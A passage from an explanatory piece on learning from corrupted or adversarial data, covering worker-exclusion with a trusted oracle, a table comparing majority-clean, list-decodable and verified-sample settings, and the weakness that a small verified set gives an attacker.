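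If support for the leading label is below the limit, the learner asks the trusted source and excludes every worker who answered incorrectly. In this example, each such question removes at least 19.8 per cent of the remaining workers but only about 1 per cent of the reliable ones. Five questions are enough to give the reliable workers a majority. Zeng and Shen prove that if η is below α/16, the number of trusted answers and the average number of labels per example depend only on α, not on the size of the training set. Like the earlier methods that exclude workers, this one can fail if the adversary takes over new workers between questions.

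### Three kinds of trust

| What the learner can trust | What it can return | If the adversary may choose new targets at every step |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the samples are clean, but it doesn't know which | One answer | Still one answer, with an error floor |
| A smaller fraction α is clean, but it doesn't know which | A list of about 1/α answers | The list may become very long |
| A fraction α is clean, and it also has a few verified samples | One answer | Still one answer, if the verified samples stay out of reach |

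The last column is partly inferred, for the reasons given above, and it assumes that the clean gradients are well behaved at every parameter the learner visits.

When the answer depends on a small verified set, an attacker also needs to corrupt only a few samples to change it. In the three-cluster case, an attacker who replaces the one verified reading with 25 moves the answer by 20 without changing the other 900. If a clean majority had decided the answer, changing one reading would have made almost no difference. The verified samples must also be random draws from the true distribution. If people verify only the cases that are easiest to check, the learner may choose the wrong candidate even though every verified sample is genuine.
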